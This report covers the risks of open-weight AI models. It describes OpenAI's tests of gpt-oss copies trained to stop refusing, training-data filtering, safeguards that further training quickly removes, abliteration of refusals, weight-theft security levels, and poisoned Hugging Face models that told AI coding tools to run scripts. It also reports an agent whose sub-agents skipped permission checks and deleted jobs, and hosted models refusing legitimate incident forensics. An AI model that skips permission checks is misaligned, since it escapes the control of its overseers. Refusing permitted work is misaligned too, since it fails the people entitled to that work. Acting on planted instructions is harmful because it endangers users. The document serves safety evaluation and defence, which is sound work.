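In August 2025, OpenAI published tests of gpt-oss-120b that included a set of questions on the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and the copy exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. Reporting only the zero would have given readers a very misleading picture of what the weights could do.

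Tse and colleagues also argue in their framework that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that simulated tampering comes closer to showing what somebody could get out of the weights. They recommend judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced user could make from it.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of releasing gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion weights. They made one modified copy for biology and another for cybersecurity, and released neither. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the company's danger level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

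The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own best training methods. They trained the biology copy to use a web browser and gave it specialist material to learn from, including laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted mistakes. They trained the cybersecurity copy on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

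### What the modified copies could do

Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models at the time. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger level, which for biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If a modified gpt-oss could not beat o3, it was presumably below that level too. They also compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

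The table gives the biology results. The comparisons with other models come from Wallace and colleagues, and some of the expert scores come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Task | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models | Against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Explain stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference | Above the approximate expert score of 20% |
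| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that usually take hands-on experience | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| ProtocolQA | Find a mistake in a published laboratory procedure | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Below the expert mark of 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find a mistake in an unpublished procedure | Worse | Clearly better | Below the expert mark of 36.4% |

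The modified copy knew a great deal but was worse than good scientists at working out why an experiment had failed. In four more biology tests that the nonprofit SecureBio ran with OpenAI, the copy performed on average about as well as o3, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

The two models were about equal on Tacit Knowledge, despite the one-point lead. Wallace and colleagues tested a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training, while the model card covers the version OpenAI released and shows o3 ahead on the same test.

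In cybersecurity, extra training hardly helped. OpenAI reports that the modified copy scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles. In five simulated computer networks, where a model has to link several steps of an attack, none of the models succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tests, so training away its refusals could not reveal any hidden ability. It mostly failed through general mistakes, such as misjudging how long a command would take or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

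Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve three-quarters of the professional puzzles given 367 attempts at each. Someone privately searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live system so many attempts would probably expose an attacker trying to stay hidden.

The cybersecurity result was reassuring about gpt-oss in 2025, but it is weak evidence about the open models of 2026. GLM-5.3, for example, has proved able to build working attacks. OpenAI's method remains more useful than the figures it produced.

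The tests may have understated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. The specialist data were limited and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, the model used simple tools, and most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. But the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added to existing open models, because Wallace and colleagues did not give its rivals the same extra training. With that training, a rival that already matched the modified gpt-oss might have beaten it.

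Publishing gpt-oss could also be riskier than hosting o3, even though gpt-oss is the weaker model. The comparison measures only ability, and gpt-oss can run on a single 80-gigabyte chip, where OpenAI can't monitor its use.

### The outside review and the decision to release

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and replaced an outdated virology test.

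METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, but METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may be an urgent recommendation, which METR considers only partly addressed, that OpenAI state clearly what results would put a model at the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

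The most serious weakness in the evidence for the release is that OpenAI did not publish its thresholds. Outsiders can see most of the scores but cannot check whether the "not High" rating follows from them. If OpenAI did set the thresholds in advance, it could easily have published them and ruled out the suspicion that it had adjusted them to fit the results.

METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not consider whether the company should release the model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between a confidential draft and the published paper. METR says this did not change its conclusions.

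METR also did not examine attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology company that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the result, though the company may not intend any harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that developers should describe in detail the actors they are worried about before running any tests, because a reassuring result applies only to the attacker they simulated. It quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

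OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified copies did not reach the High level. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, though they concede that the model might add a small amount of dangerous ability.

OpenAI's case that gpt-oss added little depended partly on timing. OpenAI had planned to compare gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the modified copy of gpt-oss generally did better than R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with its own model. If it had finished testing before they came out, its case would have been weaker.

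Even so, OpenAI did more than the other developers that Casper and colleagues checked, none of which reported a tampering test. Developers of closed models also have good reason to run these tests, since they would show how much harm a leak could do.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model not to use some of its knowledge. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material during pre-training, the main training run, in which it gains most of its knowledge from a huge collection of text. If the developer removes the dangerous parts of that collection, an attacker has no hidden knowledge to uncover and must teach the model the material from scratch.

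In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch. The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights each, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the documents in the first and longest stage of pre-training. A milder version used a small model to check the flagged documents in the last stage and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

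O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a standard four-option multiple-choice test, made up of harmless questions about topics close to biological weapons. A model could have scored 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran another version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

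The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities such as general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them further on about 300 million tokens of relevant science, for up to 10,000 steps that each adjust the weights slightly. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards that developers add after pre-training.

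This is the best experimental evidence that a developer can build a lasting safeguard into open weights, but the attack used to test it was limited. It took 17 hours on two data-centre chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. A patient attacker could continue for longer. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of training steps may cost only tens of dollars, and that nobody yet knows whether collecting suitable training material would delay attackers for long.

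Filtering also fails if somebody gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and put a passage containing the answer in front of each one. The filtered models did well. An attacker with a web browser or a folder of scientific papers could give a model similar passages.

How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model, so the model may add little. But a novice may not know what to look for or how to use it. Experts are better than novices at finding specialist information, and Casper and colleagues expect that the same may be true of models. If so, a model without specialist knowledge would still be less useful as an assistant. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

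O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false information about biological threats. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics. They suspect that even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

### Whether filtering works in larger models

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered the training data to remove hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same cuts. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but it did not.

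Two differences between the studies could explain why their results seem to conflict. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their list flagged, while OpenAI left about half of several collections in place, which may be enough for a model to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues also compared models that differed only in their data, whereas OpenAI compared two separate products, so some other difference between them could have hidden an effect. The gpt-oss result shows that light filtering can achieve very little, but it isn't good evidence against strict filtering.

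Wallace and colleagues see one consolation. If removing the data made so little difference, an attacker might also gain little by putting it back.

Scale is the bigger uncertainty. gpt-oss has about 17 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models can learn more from fewer examples. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still listed scaling among the unsolved problems because it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Strict filters also remove many harmless documents, and a biologist might notice the loss even though tests of general knowledge may not detect it.

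How well filtering works also depends on the type of danger. Casper and colleagues judge from the research so far that it works best when it removes a whole field of science. Its results have been less durable for narrow scientific topics and for attitudes, such as a tendency to write abuse. Hacking may be especially hard to filter, because fixing a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. Developers therefore have a promising way to reduce the biological risk of open weights, where defences are slow, but nothing comparable for the cybersecurity risk that worried people about GLM-5.3.

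### Safeguards added after pre-training

Most developers rely on safeguards added after a model's initial training. These include ordinary refusal training, "unlearning" methods that try to erase particular knowledge, and training meant to make safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues report that further training has repeatedly undone the best methods within dozens of steps. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands of training examples, but the best result when other researchers attack is several hundred steps. More durable defences tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

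Tse and colleagues found that some leading unlearning methods failed after further training on as few as ten examples unrelated to the hidden knowledge. The methods had concealed the knowledge rather than removed it. *Deep Ignorance* quotes an explanation from Jain and colleagues, who found in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It worked about as well as filtering the training data against ordinary questions and, unlike filtering, stopped models from using dangerous passages included in the prompt. But even harmless further training quickly made it ineffective, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. Combining the two methods gave the best protection, though it still failed when an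 attacker used both further training and a passage containing the answer.

Harmless training can weaken a safeguard, so legitimate users may remove one by accident. A clinic that adapts a model to write medical notes, for example, could make it less safe without knowing it.

Fragile safeguards also matter more in bigger models. The "safety gap" is the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that this gap widens as models grow, probably because larger models have more dangerous ability for the safeguards to hide. If so, tests of the released version will miss more of that ability, and worst-case tests will become more important with each generation.

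Weak safeguards still hold back unskilled users, but this benefit is much the same whether people got the finished model from the developer or from a torrent.

### The effect of which checkpoint gets out

How a leak compares with a prepared release depends on when in training each safeguard was added. Filtering the training data takes effect from the start, so even an early checkpoint of a filtered model should lack the dangerous knowledge. Refusal training comes near the end, so a stolen early checkpoint would not include it.

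An early checkpoint may be less useful than the finished model. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to reason through problems and use tools only after pre-training. A leaked checkpoint from before that later training would not refuse requests, but it would also be a poor assistant. Experts could do the missing training themselves, while most other people would do better with the official release.

The most dangerous checkpoint to lose is probably a late one with all of the model's abilities and no refusals. Companies make such versions for testing. Wallace and colleagues made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. OpenAI made one of ChatGPT agent, a hosted product that it had treated as High risk in biology. A thief who took the ChatGPT agent version would get what refusal training is supposed to keep from the public, with no further work. Worst-case tests help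 developers decide whether to release a model, but they also leave the developer with files that it needs to guard more carefully than the official model.

If the finished version of a model leaks, it has the same refusals and the same gaps in its knowledge as an official release of those files, so an attacker faces the same work in both cases. The official release may come with better documentation and a checksum, but these don't make the model any harder to misuse.

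The difference between a release and a leak can be bigger if the company filters only the models it plans to publish. It may leave dangerous knowledge in a hosted model because scientists find it useful and the company can control who sees it through its servers. A leak of the hosted model would then be worse than a release of the filtered one, even after attackers had tampered with both. But publishing the filtered model doesn't stop the hosted one from leaking. Tse and colleagues describe early research on creating this difference deliberately, by training certain abilities into separate modules and leaving those modules out of the public weights. So far this has worked only in small models.

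Neither OpenAI nor O'Brien and colleagues compared a leaked checkpoint with a prepared release of the same model. The closest comparison is in *Deep Ignorance*, between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, and the difference between them persisted through a good deal of tampering. That is evidence about models trained on different data, such as a company's public model and its private one. It is much weaker evidence about two checkpoints from a single training run, which share most of their data.

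A developer could test directly whether safeguards last without leaking any weights. It would give an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint without refusals and the version it planned to publish to separate teams with equal budgets. Each team would try to make its model as dangerous as possible, and the developer would record how dangerous the model became and what the work cost. If the planned release ended up as dangerous as the late checkpoint for only a few hundred dollars more, its refusals would be a weak reason to prefer a release to a leak. If it stayed less capable than the late checkpoint even after expensive tampering, the developer would have good evidence that preparing the model for release had made a lasting difference.

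## How likely weights are to be stolen, and what lowers the chance

A checkpoint without refusals endangers the public only if somebody takes it from the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examines how that could happen. It sorts attackers into five classes and defences into five levels. Anthropic's safety policy now refers to the defence levels.

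### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 people, including security staff at leading AI companies, government specialists and experts on insider threats, and searched published reports for real attacks. They identified 38 ways to reach weights or get closer to them. Some are routine, such as guessing a password or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribery, a spy who applies for a job or, in the most extreme case, soldiers taking over the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, though not necessarily against AI companies.

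The interviewees helped score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for attackers with the resources of a state, so a company that prepares only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

Each security level (SL) should stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones, and includes the measures from the levels below.

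| Level | Strongest attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack many targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, approval by several people, test attacks by an elite outside team |
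| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks, very strict limits on suppliers |

The same state can be an SL4 or an SL5 threat, depending on how much it wants the model. The top states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they reserve their best people and methods for a handful of operations. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 security was not yet possible, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

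The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a priority operation by a top state. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

### What the defences cost

A company can start by keeping fewer copies of the weights, because it can't watch copies it has lost track of. It also has to limit who can access them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Researchers who lose access have to wait for permission or give up some experiments. A restricted program that lets staff work with the weights without copying the files would ease this problem, but it takes work to build and may not support experiments its designers didn't foresee.

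Limits on outgoing data work because weight files are so large. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy GLM-5.3, which is about 1.5 terabytes, in a little over three hours. At a hundredth of that speed, copying would take two weeks, giving the security team much longer to notice. Researchers found in 2026 that compression can make weights faster to steal, so developers should not rely on file size alone. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others expected them to fail against thieves and seriously disrupt legitimate work.

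Protected hardware can help secure the weights while a model is running. A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so someone who controls the machine may be able to read them. Confidential computing does the calculation inside a part of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot inspect. The experts overwhelmingly supported it as a next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged that it wasn't ready for commercial use. SL4 and SL5 may also require companies to redesign their data centres. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault, so customers might face a longer outage.

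A company can make theft by insiders harder by requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights. Bribing one person is then not enough to steal them, but urgent work may have to wait until a colleague is free. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. Staff may resent these tests, and the experts disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration or a company's culture.

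Outside testers can find weaknesses that a company's own staff have stopped noticing. For SL3, RAND recommends giving an elite team of testers substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. This testing takes money and engineers' time. The testers also learn how to break in, so the company has to vet them carefully.

### Where Anthropic says it stands

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) described protections for the weights of its stronger models, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee, and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic designed them to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminals and corporate spies. This goal excluded both state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with state-level resources.

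Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore does not claim to stop even an ordinary employee with the right permissions. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 appears to promise less than RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop disgruntled employees.

Six months later, Anthropic still excluded nation-state attackers and said that no leading developer could currently stop them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's summary of the company's second report. This admission is stronger evidence about Anthropic's own security than about that of its competitors, whose systems Anthropic has presumably not inspected.

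Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says developers will probably need something like SL4 once their models can replace the rare experts who could design new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't. Its own plan includes experimental projects to stop the best-resourced attackers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company lowered no existing protections when it made SL4 a recommendation.

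Anthropic argues that if it paused to build stronger protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. This argument is somewhat persuasive for theft, since a thief can choose the worst-protected of several similar models. It is much weaker when one company's model is clearly ahead, because thieves then have only one target.

Outsiders have publicly checked little of this. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports, but the trust had not done so for the August report (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. This was a useful test, but the employee was not trying to steal weights.

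The August report also describes a monitoring failure. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the deletion, and it has no record to confirm that the deletion was an accident. A person or agent quietly copying files would not leave such an obvious sign.

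Anthropic withheld caveats about six of its ten listed controls from the public version. This is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help thieves, but it means readers can't tell how strong the controls are. An independent auditor could read the full version and publish only an overall conclusion.

### Motives for theft

Stolen weights save the thief most of the cost of developing a model. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023.

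A criminal might steal weights to run a model that no company can monitor, or to sell them. A rival company could save money and learn some of the developer's methods, though it would struggle to explain where its new product came from. A state might use the model for hacking or weapons research, or look for weaknesses in it if adversaries rely on it.

States have good reasons to keep stolen weights secret. If a state published them, its rivals would get the model, and the developer would start looking for the intruder, who might be waiting to steal the next version. The developer might also recognise its model from a fingerprint. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

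A state that steals weights may also fail to keep them secret. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In 2017 WikiLeaks published CIA documents about the agency's hacking tools. Secretly stolen weights could become public in the same way, years after the theft.

### Distillation, stolen techniques and catching up

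Competitors may be able to get a similar model through distillation, without taking the weights. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, have carried out distillation attacks on its models since February 2026, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic competes with these companies. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, so people who cite its work on "theft" may be referring to cases in which no weights left the developer.

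Anthropic counts distillation as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more records of the model's work and uses them to make another model better at risky tasks such as hacking. To prevent this, it shows users summaries of the model's reasoning, which are less useful as training material. In Anthropic's tests, its defences clearly reduced the copying model's gains in coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. According to ai.rud.is, the company calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them.

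Blocking distillation may also encourage theft. Anthropic expects weights to become a more attractive target as it blocks other ways of obtaining its models' abilities. A company that tightens its rules for customers may therefore need to strengthen its weight security too.

A rival could also steal the techniques that make a model better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found these techniques harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads. An employee can reveal one in conversation at a conference, which limits on outgoing data can't prevent. Strong protection would restrict what researchers can discuss with colleagues and where they can travel, which would probably disrupt their work more than guarding a few large files.

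These techniques are valuable because they reduce the computing power a rival needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model two years later takes an eighth as much computing power. A rival that steals the techniques gets this reduction sooner, though an honest competitor can get much of it by waiting for published research or making the same discoveries.

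Even perfect weight security would therefore only delay the spread of similar abilities. The delay may be short, since open models have been catching up with closed ones within months. But a rival's model differs from a leaked copy because its developer can still choose what to train into it and whether to publish it. Someone who wants the original model without its refusals would also still have to steal the weights.

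### More holders, more places to steal from

Thieves need only one copy of the weights, so they can target whoever protects them worst. If a developer with SL3 security sends its weights to a university laboratory with SL1 security, a moderately skilled hacker who could not breach the developer's security could get the same files from the laboratory.

Each approval for a gated download raises the chance of theft by giving more people access to the weights. Approving 500 researchers gives access to far more people than the few dozen that some of RAND's experts would allow inside a company. The developer can check applicants' identities and ask how they will store the files, but it cannot monitor their computers, and even an honest, careful recipient can be hacked. A gated download therefore suits models whose public leak the developer could tolerate. For more dangerous models, it is safer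 to let researchers use the model on the developer's own machines.

Cloud companies hold the weights of closed models too, because developers rent computers from them. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers, and that Anthropic probably could not withstand corporate spies at the companies that host its models. The claim about Anthropic is an outsider's untested inference, and Anthropic includes corporate espionage among the threats it protects against. But the general point is sound, since Anthropic itself expects more exposure as it adds computers from providers whose security varies.

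### Whether theft is inevitable

A top state could probably steal the weights of any leading model if it made this a priority. RAND's conclusion about SL5 and Anthropic's admission about its own defences both support this. Attackers are also getting help from AI. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, states that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents in hacking operations. CyberScoop describes a case in which attackers used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

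Whether a state will succeed is less certain. Even the most capable states run few top-priority operations, and a state that can distil the model or catch up within months may prefer to use its best hackers elsewhere.

RAND's scores, which run from 1 to 5, roughly rate the chance that a single operation completes one step, usually against an average technology company with SL1 security. They do not give the probability of a theft. Repeated attempts would raise the chance of success, and better security would lower it. Anthropic's account of its weight security names the attackers the company does not expect to stop, but gives no percentages. The yearly rates in Commey's model are illustrative. Anyone who uses these sources to estimate p, the chance of a public leak, has to choose the number using their own judgement.

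The estimate should treat secret theft and public leaks separately. In a hypothetical case, a state has a 60% chance of stealing a model's weights and, if it succeeds, a 5% chance of publishing them or losing control of them. The chance of a public leak by this route is 3%. If criminals, insiders and partners add an independent 7% chance, the total chance of a public leak is about 10%, even though the weights are more likely than not to be stolen.

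Better control of insiders and partners might cut the 7% to 2%. The chance of a public leak would then fall to about 5%, even if the developer's defences against the state didn't improve. Most of the measures needed belong to SL2 and SL3, so a developer can make a public leak much less likely before SL5 becomes possible.

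## What users did with weights after they became public

Most public weights were officially released rather than leaked, so nearly all the evidence about how people use public weights comes from open-weight models. People have removed these models' refusals and used the models to build tools for faking nude pictures of politicians, investigate a break-in and cut their companies' computing bills. Many of them could have done the same with leaked weights, but some needed the developer's permission.

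### Models with the refusals removed

Abliteration, a word made from "ablation" and "obliteration", is now the most common way to remove refusals from models on Hugging Face. A user runs a model on sets of harmful and harmless requests and compares its internal activity on the two sets to find a pattern that occurs when it refuses. The user then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. This usually takes less computing power than fine-tuning and leaves most of the model's knowledge intact.

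The American radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the site had more than 6,500 models in July with the labels "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". In October, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported more than 8,000 for the search term "abliterated" alone. The searches differ, so the figures don't give a reliable monthly growth rate, but there are clearly many more of these models than in 2024.

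These totals do not show how many people use the models or what they do with them. One modified model can appear many times because people upload compressed versions of it in several sizes. Anyone can also call a model uncensored, whether or not it is. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study of modified models, started with 8,608 repositories (pages that each hold a model's files) and had to identify which contained models adapted to bypass safeguards.

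Download counts are closer to a measure of use. In June 2026 Hugging Face showed 437,000 downloads for an uncensored version of Google's Gemma 4, 61,900 for one of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and 5,070 for another Gemma model, so a few models may account for most of the use. But one person or program can download the same file repeatedly, and uploaders can inflate the figures. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a malicious imitation of an OpenAI model that showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, probably because somebody had inflated the count to make the model look trustworthy.

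The totals also leave out people who misuse a model without modifying it. They have no reason to look for an abliterated copy if they can get what they want from the official files. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. If he is roughly right, the number of abliterated models will rise whenever developers publish more models, even if nobody does more harm. Many users also have innocent reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse, such as writing violent fiction or testing their own company's security.

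### What hosting platforms can remove

A platform can delete a model, close the uploader's account or make visitors request access. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model whose uploader had marketed it for cyberattacks, while plenty of others that could help with attacks stayed up. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* mentions the removal of a modified GLM-5.3 for breaking the site's content policy, which may be the same case. A rule against advertising a model for crime is easier to enforce than a rule against models that criminals could use, which would also cover many models that security researchers want. However, an uploader can avoid the advertising rule by writing a blander description.

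Removing harmful tools works poorly even when their purpose is obvious. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that one user hosted more than a dozen tools for making fake nude pictures of political figures, although Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without consent. Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after earlier investigations by journalists, but many others remained, and most of the users Transformer had previously identified still seemed to have their accounts.

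Deleted models can also survive elsewhere. Qazinform quotes technology bloggers who urged people to save GLM-5.3 and other models on their own computers in case Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face restricted access. People without the hardware to run GLM-5.3 can use an abliterated (uncensored) version on someone else's. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that Abliteration.ai offers this version through a web browser and an API, and has not yet introduced robust identity checks. If Hugging Face deleted every abliterated copy of GLM-5.3, the service could continue from its own.

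Legal pressure on the companies that rent out a model as large as GLM-5.3 may therefore prevent more misuse than deleting files. Neither measure would achieve much once people have a model small enough to fit on a laptop.

### Crimes and attacks

The political deepfake tools are among the clearest examples of misuse because they have little legitimate use. Each is a small file that fine-tunes an image model to depict a particular person, and the ones Transformer found work with a downloadable model that people mainly use for pornography. Creating pornographic images of real people without their consent is illegal in the UK and some American states. Transformer counted tools rather than images or victims, so the amount of harm is unknown.

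Criminals have also attacked people who download models. In November 2026 the security project malspark scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five "uncensored" ones that could infect a user's computer. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that two of them hid a Windows program after the weights. An update then made the model begin every reply with a command that would unpack and run the program. The other three instructed AI coding tools to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times. Hugging Face disabled them, but *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a copy of one was still available through Ollama.

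These attacks exploit users' trust in a download and would work just as well if the model were useless. They are still a reason to prefer official releases, because users can get the weights from the developer's page.

There are fewer well-documented attacks that used an open-weight language model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, malware that used an open-weight Qwen model to write the commands it ran on victims' computers. The attackers used a hosted copy of the model, which the malware reached through Hugging Face's API. The most prominent AI-driven attack of 2026, the July intrusion at Hugging Face, came from OpenAI's models during a test. Hugging Face could not tell at first whether the attacker was using an open-weight model or a hosted one.

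That uncertainty is typical, and it biases the sample of recorded cases. In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News notes that Anthropic could see this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. Someone doing the same with a downloaded model would leave no logs with the developer. Counting known cases would therefore overstate the danger of hosted models relative to open ones, and the scarcity of recorded crimes involving open weights is only weak evidence that few people commit them.

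*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked out flaws in the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It then built exploits for six recent releases, at about $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Nobody is known to have carried out this attack on real users, but ordinary criminals could easily afford it.

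### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The best-documented benefit of open weights in 2026 came during that July intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines. From there, a system of AI agents collected credentials and spread into several internal groups of computers over a weekend. The company's AI monitoring detected the intrusion, and staff then had to reconstruct the agents' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

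Hugging Face's staff first gave the log to hosted models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, trace which credentials the agents had reached and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

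OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun using open models to contain and reconstruct the attack when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this account because its business is hosting open models, but OpenAI had good reason to play the incident down.

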